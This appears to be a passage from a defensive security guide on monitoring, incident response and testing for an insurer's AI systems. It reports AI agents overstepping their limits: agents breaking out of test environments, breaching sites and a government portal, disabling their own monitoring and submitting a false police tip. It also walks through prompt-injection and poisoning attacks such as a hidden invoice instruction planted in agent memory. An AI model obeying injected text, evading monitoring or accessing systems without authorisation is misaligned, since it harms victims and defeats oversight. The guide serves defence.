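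For the fourth step, the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) provides a shared format for security events. According to VentureBeat's *OCSF explained*, security teams without a shared format spend time rewriting field names so they can search records from different products together. AWS says version 1.8.0, released in March 2026, added fields for the AI model, token use and the role of each message. *AOS tracing with OCSF*, from the security non-profit OWASP, maps agent actions such as tool use to an existing OCSF event type, so an existing SIEM can read them.

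Joining the logs depends on values that appear in more than one of them. The table follows one of System C's jobs through five logs.

| Log | Entry for job 8812 | Value that links it to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Email | A supplier's invoice arrives at 10:02 | Message number |
| Identity | The login system issues a 15-minute token to System C's account at 10:03 | Job number, account name |
| AI | The agent looks up one supplier and requests a payment of $4,800 | Message number, job number |
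| Database | System C's account reads 212 supplier records between 10:04 and 10:09 | Account name, time |
| Network | The agent's server connects only to approved addresses | Server address, time |

None of these entries would cause concern alone, but the AI log has one lookup and the database log has 212. Either the agent's software is failing to log some of its calls, or somebody has copied the token and is using it from another machine. The source address of the database requests should show which explanation is right.

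The join fails if the clocks differ by a few minutes or if three agents share an account. The insurer can log only its own side of the connection to the hosted models and depends on the provider for the rest.

### Three detection rules

The insurer could start with one rule for each system. The blue team would adjust the numbers in these rules after watching normal use.

The rule for System C looks for an agent using a tool outside its task. It needs a short list of the tools for each kind of task. Processing an invoice requires the email, supplier lookup and payment tools, while answering a supplier's question requires only email and supplier lookup.

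```
FOR each tool call by System C:
  IF the tool is not on the list for the current job
  OR the job has already looked up more than 3 suppliers
  THEN suspend the job and alert the blue team
```

The agent's permissions allow all three tools, so the permission check would let through a payment during a supplier query, but this rule would stop it. The rule will sometimes stop a legitimate job, for example when a supplier asks a question and attaches an invoice to the same email. It will also miss an attack that stays within the task, such as an inflated invoice from an approved supplier.

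For System A, the blue team looks for queries that suggest model extraction. Besides sending many queries, somebody copying a model usually chooses them systematically, often by changing one value at a time to see how the score moves. (With System B, the model an attacker copied would be the provider's, and the insurer would mostly suffer a larger bill.)

```
FOR each account that queries System A, over the past 24 hours:
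  IF it has requested more than 5 times its usual number of scores
  AND over half of its queries match an earlier one in all fields but one
  AND under 10% of the claims it scored exist in the claims database
  THEN alert the blue team
```

Data scientists testing a new release would trigger the query-limit alert, so they should use a separate test account. An attacker could stay under the limit by spreading queries over several weeks or several stolen accounts. The team can make that harder by also counting queries per computer and per department.

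The rule for System B looks for records that have nothing to do with the person asking.

```
FOR each customer record that System B retrieves:
  IF the record belongs to someone other than the logged-in customer
  AND the insurer has no authority on file to act for that person
  THEN withhold the answer and alert the blue team
```

The authority check covers joint policyholders and brokers. System B's software already adds the logged-in customer's number to every request, so this rule should produce an alert only if that protection has failed. Such an alert justifies a phone call at night. The SIEM should take each record's owner from the database log, because a fault that makes the assistant's software fetch the wrong record could also make it log the wrong owner.

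AI assistants for staff are harder to monitor, since an internal document seldom has a single owner. The blue team could look for documents from departments an employee has never asked about, but people change projects, so that rule would produce many more false alarms.

### How many alerts are real

Rules with exact conditions can't detect a cleverly worded prompt injection, so many teams add a detector that scores the text of each conversation. CoSAI suggests using language models for this. The main difficulty is the large number of harmless conversations, which can trigger many false alarms.

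Suppose 4 of System B's 40,000 daily conversations are attacks, and the insurer buys a detector that catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent conversations. It will flag 3.8 attacks a day on average (95 per cent of 4) and about 400 innocent conversations (1 per cent of 39,996). Fewer than 1 in 100 alerts will be for a real attack. If each alert takes an analyst five minutes to check, a day's alerts will take about 34 hours.

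A better catch rate would hardly change this, because even a detector that caught every attack would produce only 4 real alerts among 404. The false-alarm rate matters far more. At 0.1 per cent, there would be about 40 false alerts a day, and about 9 per cent of alerts would be real. For half of all alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent conversation in 10,500.

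Few detectors are that accurate, but the team can combine a detector with other signals. For example, the model's output sometimes requests records using a customer number that does not match the logged-in customer. The software ignores the number but can log the attempt. Suppose this happens in 80 per cent of attacks and in 2 per cent of innocent conversations, where a customer might be asking about a spouse's policy. If the blue team receives an alert only when both signals are present, it gets about 3 real alerts a day (80 per cent of 3.8) and 8 false ones (2 per cent of 400).

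| Method | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with 1% false alarms | 3.8 | 400 | 0.9% |
| Detector with 0.1% false alarms | 3.8 | 40 | 8.7% |
| Detector with 1% false alarms, plus a mismatched customer number | 3.0 | 8 | 28% |

Checking eleven alerts takes about an hour, but the insurer now misses roughly one attack a day, compared with one every five days using the detector alone. It can catch some of the missed attacks by having an analyst read a small sample of the conversations with only one signal.

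The calculation for the combined method assumes that the two signals are independent in innocent conversations, which may not be true. A customer who pastes in a long letter about a spouse's claim could easily set off both. If 20 per cent of the innocent conversations that the detector flags also contain a mismatched number, the combined method will produce 80 false alerts a day, and fewer than 4 per cent of its alerts will be real.

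The team can estimate the detector's false-alarm rate before relying on it by running it for two weeks with the alerts switched off. It would score 560,000 conversations, nearly all of them innocent, so the share it flags would be a good estimate. The trial would be of little use for measuring the catch rate, because nobody would know how many attacks the detector missed. A supplier's claimed catch rate of 95 per cent is probably optimistic if it comes from a fixed list of known attacks, since the adaptive attackers that Nasr and colleagues studied got past most filters.

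An alert helps only if someone acts on it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted the company on 27 June, and that OpenAI said it missed or failed to act on several warnings. The insurer should give each rule a named owner, a time limit for looking at an alert and a first step. It should repair or switch off any rule whose alerts people have stopped reading.

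### What drift monitoring can reveal about poisoning

Drift is a change over time in what a model receives or produces. To monitor it, the team records the distribution of inputs and outputs during a reference period and compares each later period's distribution with that baseline. Drift monitoring can easily miss a well-aimed data poisoning attack, though teams sometimes use it to detect poisoning because poisoning can cause drift.

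Suppose System A scores 30,000 claims a quarter and flags 3 per cent of them, or 900. These normally include 9 of the 45 claims for cracked phone screens. A fraud ring then poisons the training data, and the next release flags none of the 45. The total falls from 900 to 891, well within the typical chance variation of about 30. The change is obvious when cracked-screen claims are counted separately, because if the model were still flagging one in five, the chance of no flags in 45 claims would be about 1 in 23,000.

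The insurer should therefore track the flagged share for each claim type as well as the total, although this brings back the problem of false alarms. If each of 200 claim types has a 1 per cent chance of crossing its threshold at random in a given quarter, the team should expect two false alarms every quarter.

Drift also has harmless causes. A hailstorm or a new type of policy changes the claims that arrive, and CoSAI lists both environmental changes and poisoning as explanations for drift. The team can narrow down the cause by running the same recent claims through the current and previous releases of System A. If the scores match, the model's behaviour on those claims has not changed, so the claims must be different. If the scores differ, the team looks at what changed in the training data.

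Some poisoning, such as a backdoor whose trigger nobody has used yet, produces no drift. If the attacker poisoned the data before the reference period began, the poisoned behaviour is already part of the baseline. Slow poisoning can also escape notice if the team keeps updating its baseline to the most recent quarter, because each quarter differs only slightly from the one before. A fixed baseline from a release that investigators checked thoroughly helps with this. The team still needs the checks on training data and the random sample of claims scored as safe.

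The insurer can't inspect the training data behind System B, but it can send the assistant the same 200 questions every night and compare the answers with earlier ones. It has to ask each question several times because the answers vary even when the system hasn't changed. A lasting change in the answers means something in the system has changed, and the model version field may show what.

### How much to keep

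A System B conversation takes up about 50 KB, including the retrieved documents. At 40,000 conversations a day, that is 2 GB daily, or about 730 GB a year.

The total can be several times larger if the software logs the same messages repeatedly. Each time a customer writes, the software sends the model the whole conversation so far, and OpenTelemetry's prompt field contains all of it. In a conversation with ten exchanges of 5 KB each, the log would contain the opening exchange ten times and take up 275 KB instead of 50 KB. That comes to 11 GB a day, or 4 TB a year. Storing each message once and referring to it afterwards avoids the duplication.

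Disk space for 730 GB is cheap, but SIEM suppliers often charge by the amount of data they take in, and somebody has to look after the logs. The cost of logging therefore belongs in the same comparison as the cost of any other measure. Sending only the short fields to the SIEM reduces that cost. At 2 KB a conversation, those fields come to 80 MB a day, or about 29 GB a year.

Sampling is a poor way to save money on security logs. If the insurer keeps a random tenth of its conversations, it will on average lose the records of nine out of ten attacks. Monitoring teams often sample because a tenth of the traffic is enough for measuring speed. Groves notes that a company's existing sampling rules will apply to AI spans automatically, so the blue team should check those rules before relying on the records. OpenTelemetry recommends that software saving full text to a separate store do so even when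 the span is dropped by sampling.

Deleting text after a fixed time is safer than never recording it. Investigators need the records for at least as long as an attack usually takes to discover. Microsoft warns that common privacy settings, such as minimal logging and short retention, leave investigators with less evidence, and advises organisations to settle the conflict between privacy and investigation before an incident. CoSAI likewise places the decision at the design stage. The insurer's blue team and privacy staff might agree on the following.

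| Record | Kept for | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Short fields for every System B conversation | 12 months | Blue team |
| Full text of every System B conversation | 90 days | Two named analysts, with a case number |
| Full text of flagged System B conversations | Until the case closes, up to 2 years | The analysts on the case |
| Everything for System C | 2 years | Blue team and head of accounts payable |

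Ninety days of full text takes up about 180 GB. System C handles a dozen invoices a day, so the insurer can keep everything.

Prompt logs are a target for attackers because they contain sensitive information. Customers tell an assistant about injuries and money troubles, and a thief who copied the log would get these details without breaking into the policy database. Employees also paste passwords into prompts. The collector and the full-text store both need the same protection as the insurer's customer records, including encryption.

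Redacting stored conversations reduces what a thief could learn. Before storing one, the software can replace each policy number with a code computed from the number and a secret key. The same number always gives the same code, so analysts can group a customer's conversations without knowing who the customer is. Software finds policy numbers and bank details easily because they have a fixed format, but it will often miss a sentence about someone's illness. Redaction can also destroy evidence. The bank account number in a malicious invoice may be the most useful evidence in it, so the insurer leaves System C's records unredacted and limits who can open them.

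People with permission to search the logs can do damage without changing anything. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) discusses searches that an AI model writes for security analysts. It warns that even a read-only search can expose sensitive fields, and a very broad one can be expensive to run. Its remedies include approved search templates, limits on the time range and number of rows, and human approval for sensitive searches. The same limits make sense for searches that people write, and the SIEM should log every search of the full text.

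### Keeping logs where the AI system cannot change them

An intruder who takes over an agent will want to remove the evidence, and can do so if the agent has write access to its own logs. Agents can also interfere with monitoring when no attacker is involved. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring during routine tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

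The insurer should have the software around the agent write the log rather than rely on the model's own account of what it did. That software sends each entry directly to a store under a separate administrator account. The agent's account can add entries but cannot read, edit or delete them, and no one can change them until the retention period ends. Logging settings need the same protection as the entries. If a coding agent works on the assistant's software, someone other than the person who gave it the task should approve any change that affects logging.

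These measures protect only the entries that reach the store. To find entries that the software never sent, the blue team compares the AI log with records that the agent does not control. If the payment system shows nine payments by System C and the AI log shows seven, two are missing from the log. The provider's monthly bill allows a similar check, since its token count should roughly match the log's. The SIEM should also raise an alert when a busy system stops sending log entries. System B averages about 28 conversations a minute, so ten minutes without an entry during working hours almost certainly means that something has broken or somebody has switched it off.

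Even an unaltered log contains text that attackers wrote. If the blue team uses a language model to summarise alerts, that model, like any other, is vulnerable to prompt injection. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers putting instructions in fields that security systems routinely log, such as the browser name in a web request. When the SIEM raises an alert containing that field, it passes the instructions to the model.

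The prototype has the SIEM remove known attack phrases and limit the length of each field before a model reads the alert. A second check then examines the alert's meaning, and the model's answer must name one of four approved actions, such as blocking an address. The prototype also reports each blocked attempt to the analysts, who would otherwise not know about it. The fixed list of actions is probably the most dependable part, for the same reason that permission limits are more dependable than filters. But an attacker might still trick the model into choosing the wrong action, such as blocking the address of System B's model provider, so a person should approve any action that would interrupt a service.

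## Responding to and recovering from an AI incident

When an alert looks real, the blue team starts its incident response process. Many teams base theirs on SP 800-61, NIST's guide to handling security incidents, and add playbooks (written procedures for types of incident such as ransomware or a stolen laptop). Teams can keep the same process for AI systems, but they need new playbooks and some changes at each stage.

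### What changes at each stage

Earlier editions of SP 800-61 divided the work into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Revision 3, published in 2025, instead arranges its recommendations under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. CoSAI notes the change but still organises its own workflow by the old phases. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) mistakenly attributes the four phases to revision 3. The mistake does little harm, because responders do much the same work under either arrangement.

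| Stage | Ordinary incident | Addition for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether it is an incident | Look for malware or a forbidden login | Judge an output that may not occur again |
| Preserving evidence | Copy disks and logs | Copy prompts, outputs, retrieved documents and the agent's notes |
| Containing | Disconnect a machine or account | Revert a model, isolate a document source or disable tools |
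| Removing the cause | Delete malware and install a patch | Find and remove poisoned data, often with no patch available |
| Restoring | Restore a backup and test it | Correct past decisions, retrain, and watch behaviour for weeks |
| Reporting | List the records an intruder opened | Work out what the model disclosed, and to whom |

### Deciding whether odd output is an incident

A strange answer from a model may come from an attack, a fault or chance. The AI Safety Institute observes that many AI incidents first look like ordinary security incidents, and that responders discover the AI cause during analysis. The analyst on duty should therefore be able to act on an output before knowing what caused it.

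The insurer could declare an incident whenever an output has led, or could soon lead, to a payment, disclosure or claims decision that its policies forbid. If the customer assistant (System B) quotes someone the wrong excess, that is a quality problem, but showing them another customer's policy is an incident, even if the cause turns out to be a programming error.

In less obvious cases, the analyst can send the same prompt and retrieved documents to the same model version several times. Reproducing the output is useful, but a failure to do so proves little, because an output that occurs in 5 per cent of runs has a 36 per cent chance of not appearing in 20 attempts.

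Microsoft advises responders to judge severity mainly by who is affected and how, since false medical information matters more than a false trivia answer from the same model. It also suggests adding AI harms to the categories on incident forms, because staff will otherwise file them under "other". A false alarm does little harm compared with a late response, so staff should be free to report odd output without proof.

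### Stopping the harm without losing the evidence

Published advice conflicts on whether containment should come first. Microsoft advises containing an incident before investigating it, and aims to reduce active harm within the first hour. CoSAI advises making forensic copies before containment. If the insurer spent 40 minutes copying files while the invoice agent (System C) continued to make payments, it would lose money. But clearing the agent's memory immediately might delete the only record of the attacker's instruction.

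Most of this conflict goes away if responders begin with actions they can undo. Blocking an agent's payments leaves the evidence intact, while clearing its memory, restarting its software or rebuilding a search index destroys some. A sensible order is:

1. Stop the harm from outside the AI system by blocking its payments, suspending its account and revoking its tokens.
2. Pause the agent's software without closing it, because closing it may erase the text it was working on.
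3. Copy the agent's notes, current prompt, system prompt, tool list, retrieved documents and search index, and record the model version. Store a hash of each copy and the name of the person who made it.
4. Ask the provider of a hosted model to keep its records of the affected sessions.
5. Clear the memory, delete the bad documents and restart the software.

Sometimes responders can't stop serious harm without destroying evidence. They should then stop the harm and record what evidence they lost. With a hosted service, they should revoke the key and leave the account open, since closing it could delete the conversation history.

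AI tools that analyse these copies will read the attacker's text, so CoSAI suggests running them in an isolated environment.

### Containing each type of system

For a classifier such as the fraud model (System A), the quickest step is to restore an earlier signed release, but the one just before the current release may be poisoned too. If a fraud ring began filing false claims nine months ago, the last three quarterly releases may all have learned from them. The insurer would then have to use an older release or withdraw the model. Without the model, about 460 claims each working day would have no fraud score, and the insurer would have to use simple rules to choose which ones investigators read.

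In a retrieval system, the team isolates the source of the bad document. If somebody has tampered with one of System B's help articles, the team can block that folder and leave the rest of the assistant running. The AI Safety Institute recommends isolating the smallest faulty part, because organisations that cannot see or control the parts separately tend to shut down everything. Until the team knows where the fault is, the insurer should turn off more than it probably needs to, such as all retrieval of customer records, and restore the parts as it clears them.

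Responding to an incident involving an agent takes several steps. The team revokes the agent's credentials, because anyone who copied a token could keep using it after the agent stops. It disables the agent's tools in the payment system and the mail server themselves, rather than through the prompt. It also copies the agent's memory and then clears it, because restarting the agent is not enough if the memory survives. CoSAI describes an attack called MINJA, in which someone with only ordinary user access gets an agent to save malicious reasoning that it later retrieves when answering other people.

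The organisation should decide in advance who may switch a system off. In CoSAI's sample assignment of roles, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer does it, and the legal team is consulted, but the system's business owner has no role. Having to consult a lawyer could cause a harmful delay if the incident happens at night. The insurer gives its duty analyst authority to act alone and requires more approval to restore a system than to stop it.

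| System | First action | Who can order it alone | What happens meanwhile | Who must agree to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fraud model | Revert to a release from before the problem | Duty analyst or lead data scientist | An older model or simple rules select claims for investigators | Head of claims and head of the blue team |
| B, customer assistant | Turn off retrieval of customer records | Duty analyst | The assistant answers general questions, and customers phone about their own policies | Head of customer service and head of the blue team |
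| C, invoice agent | Block payments and revoke tokens | Duty analyst or anyone in accounts payable | Staff pay urgent invoices by hand | Head of accounts payable and head of the blue team |

The duty analyst also needs an account that can take these actions while the AI system is misbehaving. The AI Safety Institute recommends a separate control interface with higher privileges for this purpose.

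### How far to trust the guidance

CoSAI's framework is the most detailed of the three documents, but its sample playbooks do not follow its own advice. CoSAI says a playbook should cover severity, recovery and communication. For an attack hidden in a retrieved document, its prompt injection sample calls only for filtering the document, alerting the security team and logging the incident. A team that followed this sample for System C would not copy the agent's memory, recall any payments or test the agent before restarting it. Five of the six samples include containment, but none of the five has a step for copying evidence first.

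The samples also have technical faults in their use of CACAO, a standard format for playbooks that software can run. Five of the six have the type "incident-response", which is not among the eight CACAO types CoSAI lists, and they use a "decision" step, which is not among the steps it lists. Software that enforces the standard would probably reject them. The references to MITRE ATLAS are also unreliable. AT1040 means model inversion in one of CoSAI's tables and evasion of safety filters in another, and MITRE's own technique numbers begin with AML.T. A blue team can use the samples as outlines but should write its own steps.

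The written advice is better justified. Revoking credentials, isolating systems and copying evidence are long-standing parts of incident response, and the LiteLLM compromise in October showed the damage one unrevoked key can do. Saving raw outputs is equally well justified. Emergency prompt filters have the usual weaknesses of filters but may give responders a few more hours. Microsoft likewise treats lists of blocked inputs as a necessary stopgap that fails as a permanent solution.

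CoSAI's weakest suggestion is to contain an attack on a basic language model by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each token. Going from a temperature of 1 to 0.5 squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to one. If a model is choosing between a harmful answer and a safe one, and the harmful answer has a 10 per cent chance, the change reduces that chance to about 1 per cent. But if an injected instruction has already raised it to 60 per cent, the change increases it to 69 per cent. Lowering the temperature therefore makes successful attacks more reliable, although it also makes rare failures less likely. CoSAI gives no test results for this measure, and some hosted models do not let customers change the setting.

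Microsoft's advice draws on the company's own response work. It is the only one of the three documents to discuss the strain on responders, who may spend days reading disturbing material, and it recommends scheduled breaks and planned handovers. The AI Safety Institute's document is a concept paper with hypothetical examples, and it leaves procedures for later publications. Its most ambitious proposal is an AI "incident judge" that infers the cause of a problem, chooses how to contain it and learns from the result. Like any model that reads attackers' text, the judge should have access only to actions that staff can reverse. None of the three documents measures whether following its advice reduces losses or speeds recovery.

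### One incident, hour by hour

The insurer has put the payment caps in place but has not yet split System C in two. In the spring, a criminal registered as a cleaning contractor and sent several genuine invoices, so staff approved the bank account. On a Monday in autumn, the contractor emails another invoice, this time with a hidden instruction for the agent to save a note that every job must include a $4,900 instalment to the contractor.

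| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 09:05 | The agent pays the $4,900 invoice and saves the note. It also looks up two sole traders and emails their bank details to the contractor. |
| 09:20 to 11:40 | The agent pays five genuine invoices. After each of the first four, it pays the contractor another $4,900. |
| 11:40 | It requests an eleventh payment. The payment system refuses, because the limit is ten in 24 hours, and alerts the blue team. |
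| 11:50 | The duty analyst sees five payments to one contractor in a morning and declares an incident. |
| 11:55 | The analyst blocks the agent's payments, revokes its tokens and tells the head of accounts payable. Staff take over the invoices. |
| 12:05 | Accounts payable asks the bank to recall the five payments, which total $24,500. |
| 12:15 | A developer pauses the software and copies its memory, settings and current prompt. |
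| 13:00 | The team finds the false note and traces it to the contractor's email by its message number. |
| 14:30 | The AI log reveals the email with the bank details. The privacy officer starts the clock for reporting a personal data breach. |
| Tuesday | The bank recovers three payments, leaving a loss of $9,800. The team compares all 140 of the agent's notes with the original emails and finds a second false one, planted in June. |
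| Wednesday | The developer removes both notes and changes the payment system to accept only one payment per invoice. |
| Thursday | The privacy officer files the report before 14:30. The agent restarts, with a person approving every payment for two weeks. |

The detection rule for System C missed the attack because the agent used only the tools allowed for invoices and looked up no more than three suppliers per job. The cap on the number of payments stopped the attack. The count had started at zero because automatic payments are off at weekends. On a busier day, genuine payments would have used up the limit sooner.

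Before the restart, the developer runs the poisoned email through a test copy of the agent 100 times. The model still generates a request for an extra payment in 31 runs, so the weakness remains, but the payment system blocks every one of those requests.

### Why recovery takes longer than restoring a backup

Restoring a backup does not correct what the system did before anyone noticed the attack. Suppose a poisoned release of System A ran for two quarters and scored 60,000 claims. A clean release can score them again in an hour or so. Investigators then have to read the claims that the two releases scored differently, which could take weeks. Some will be fraudulent claims that the insurer paid, and others may be honest claims that it delayed.

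The insurer should correct those records before it retrains. It labelled the missed frauds as honest when it paid them, so the next release would otherwise learn the same mistake. The new release also has to go through the usual 16 hours of checks.

Errors by System B are harder to undo if customers relied on them. The AI Safety Institute discusses a United Nations model law on automated contracting that attributes a system's actions to whoever uses it, unless the parties agree otherwise. Under that law, customers could not rely on an action if they knew, or should have known, that the insurer did not expect it. The model law binds nobody until a country adopts it, but the insurer should not assume it can disown its assistant's promises.

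Finding an AI system's past actions can take more than one search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its models had entered real systems during security tests. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which its model Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. An insurer has far fewer records, but it can make the same mistake of searching only where it expects to find something.

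To recover a retrieval system, the team has to rebuild its index from documents it trusts. The index commonly stores each passage as a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system searches those numbers when a question arrives. Deleting a document from its original folder may leave its passages in the index. Before rebuilding, the team has to check the documents' descriptive tags as well as their text. In an attack called Poison-RAG, which CoSAI summarises, the attackers changed only the tags on items and still altered what the system retrieved.

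A compromised system can still pass an ordinary quality test. CoSAI describes AgentPoison, an attack on agents' memories and document stores that worked when a request contained a trigger but lowered accuracy on other requests by at most 1 per cent. Microsoft recommends monitoring the system for a period after each stage of a repair and testing it under varied conditions. For System A, the insurer could monitor the share of claims flagged within each claim type for a full quarter and enlarge the random sample that investigators already check.

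### Two incidents in which notification came late

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails released to the Australian parliament. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal early on 19 June, Canberra time, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials.

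| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email during a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw | 88 |

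The delay caused a problem separate from the intrusion. For 83 days, Services Australia did not know to look for a flaw that, according to OpenAI's email, let the model make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. An attacker could have found it in that time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there had been no broader compromise of the country's network, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026).

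According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI wanted to finish investigating before it gave agencies a detailed account, but later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Some of the delay was on the government's side. The email went unread for almost 36 hours, and it took nine days for the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator to learn of the incident. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, adds that Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

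The second case involved a smaller error. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled out a form saying it might have information about a case. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

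Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) classes this kind of case as having minimal real-world impact. The tip was marked as spam, which supports that view. But the police could not have known it came from a test, and a detective who took it seriously might have spent days on it or contacted the victim's family. The headline of Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police as saying such cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

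If one of the insurer's systems affects an outsider, the insurer should tell them what it knows within a day or so, say what remains uncertain, and send corrections later. It should phone a named security contact if it can find one, and try again if nobody answers. It also needs to check its inbox for security reports, including at weekends. CoSAI notes that an outsider alerted Capital One to its 2019 breach, which exposed the data of over 106 million people.

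### Reporting deadlines

The law often limits how long an organisation can wait before reporting an incident. CoSAI names many of the relevant laws but leaves out their time limits, so the main limits are listed below. Which ones apply depends on the organisation's business and on where it and its customers are.

| Rule | Who must report | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations responsible for personal data | 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |
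| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, with fuller reports later |
| EU NIS2 directive | Operators of important services | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | Operators of critical infrastructure | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom, once the final rule is in force |
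| US health privacy law (HIPAA) | Health insurers and care providers | 60 days at most after discovering a breach |
| US securities rules | Listed companies | 4 business days after deciding that an incident is material |

All 50 US states also have their own breach laws. Some limits may change; for example, in November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR limit to 96 hours. The insurer's lawyers should keep a current version of this table with the playbooks.

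These laws do not cover every attack on a model. CoSAI describes attacks on a model's confidentiality, integrity or availability as breaches, but the GDPR duty applies only to breaches of personal data. The theft of System A's weights would trigger that duty only if it also exposed personal data. In the invoice incident, the two sole traders' bank details are personal data, but the theft of $9,800 does not itself trigger the GDPR.

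The time limits are short, so the team needs to find out early what a model disclosed. Under DORA, the insurer might have to classify an incident before it understands the cause. A hosted model's provider also has to tell the insurer promptly about a breach of personal data it handles for the insurer, and the contract should state how many hours the provider has to do so.

### Sharing what happened

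Organisations have no single place to share information about AI incidents, and CoSAI calls the existing arrangements fragmented. Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, through which members warn each other about attacks. The AI Incident Database collects reports from the public, and MITRE accepts submissions for ATLAS. Governments are introducing compulsory reporting, but those reports serve regulators first and may not reach other potential victims quickly.

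STIX 2.1 provides a common format for threat information, but CoSAI considers privacy law a larger obstacle to sharing it. Companies have to remove personal details before they share a record, and many decide not to do the work. AI incidents make this harder because a prompt log may contain customers' names, illnesses and bank details. Security teams are used to exchanging the hash of a malicious file or the address of an attacker's server, which usually reveals little about the victim.

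The AI Safety Institute proposes an early warning network with different levels of access, a minimum of shared information and a procedure for correcting false reports. It also wants a common protocol for deciding what to isolate when an incident affects several companies. Both were still proposals in January 2026.

The insurer can share a useful account of the incident without including customer data. It could tell other insurers that an approved supplier used hidden text to plant a false note in an agent's memory, which caused repeated payments just under the cap. It could add that a limit on the number of payments exposed the attack. It should also send the hidden text to the model's provider and the contractor's account details to its bank.

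## Testing whether the protections work

In the invoice incident, a payment cap stopped an attack that the detection rule had missed. The attack cost the insurer $9,800 and revealed the gap in the rule. The insurer could have found that gap beforehand by attacking a copy of its own system.

### How many organisations test

In IANS's survey of 113 chief information security officers, *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), 71 per cent said their organisation had not yet tested its AI systems by attacking them, and 37 per cent said such testing was not currently a priority. Only 16 per cent used red teaming designed for AI, so some of the 29 per cent that had tested may have done it once and stopped. By contrast, 66 per cent had a separate AI policy.

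The survey ran in April and May 2026 and covered varied industries and company sizes (Naidu, *80% of Optimistic CISOs Rate Leadership’s AI Risk Understanding as Fair*, 2026). The 113 respondents probably weren't a random sample, and even if they were, the true share without testing could be anywhere from about 63 to 79 per cent. Small firms often have no security chief to ask, and a chief may not know what the developers have tested. IANS also sells advice to security leaders. An earlier survey by the security company SandboxAQ similarly found that 28 per cent of organisations had completed a full AI security assessment (BetaNews, *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place*, 2025).

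### Adding AI to three existing activities

Blue teams already check software before release, have penetration testers try to break into it, and rehearse their response to incidents. They can include AI systems in all three activities.

For release checks, the team builds a set of automated test attacks. Adrian Sanabria, an adviser quoted by IANS, recommends running such tests on every deployment, including regression tests, which repeat old attacks to check that fixed weaknesses have not returned. The insurer's set for the invoice agent (System C) would start with the email that planted the false note. For the fraud model (System A), the team can take claims that investigators proved fraudulent, change the amounts and dates slightly, and count how many then pass.

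Penetration testers usually examine networks, accounts and web applications. OWASP's *AI security testing* keeps that work and adds two kinds of test. Testers also check the model's performance against expected answers, which can expose tampering, and attack the model directly. Conventional testing still finds many flaws. CyberCX (2026), a security company, reports a severe flaw in half of its penetration tests of AI applications, almost double the rate for web applications. Its customers chose to pay for a test, so these rates may not hold for other organisations.

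If the insurer's team can't test everything at once, it starts with System C because that system reads text from outsiders and can move money. Microsoft suggests rating an AI system critical if it takes in sensitive personal data or if its compromise would badly disrupt the business. All three of the insurer's systems arguably meet that description, so the rating doesn't show which to test first.

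### When to test again

A test result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. ETSI, a European standards body, tells developers in its December 2025 AI security standard to treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security tests, but smaller changes can matter just as much.

| Change | Example | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider replaces the model behind the customer assistant (System B) | All prepared attacks, then a skilled tester |
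| Prompt | A developer shortens System B's system prompt | All prepared attacks |
| Data source | System B starts retrieving letters that customers upload | New attacks hidden in letters |
| Tool | System C gains the ability to open web links | New attacks using that tool, alone and with the old ones |
| Permission | Someone raises the automatic payment limit | Payments just below, at and above the new limit |
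| Silent update by a supplier | System B's answers change overnight | All prepared attacks, compared with the last results |

The provider may update the model without notice, so the insurer runs the prepared attacks every week. The standard also says developers should help customers respond to model changes, for example by offering versioned interfaces. If the provider offers a fixed version, the insurer can test the next one before switching.

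### Writing a test

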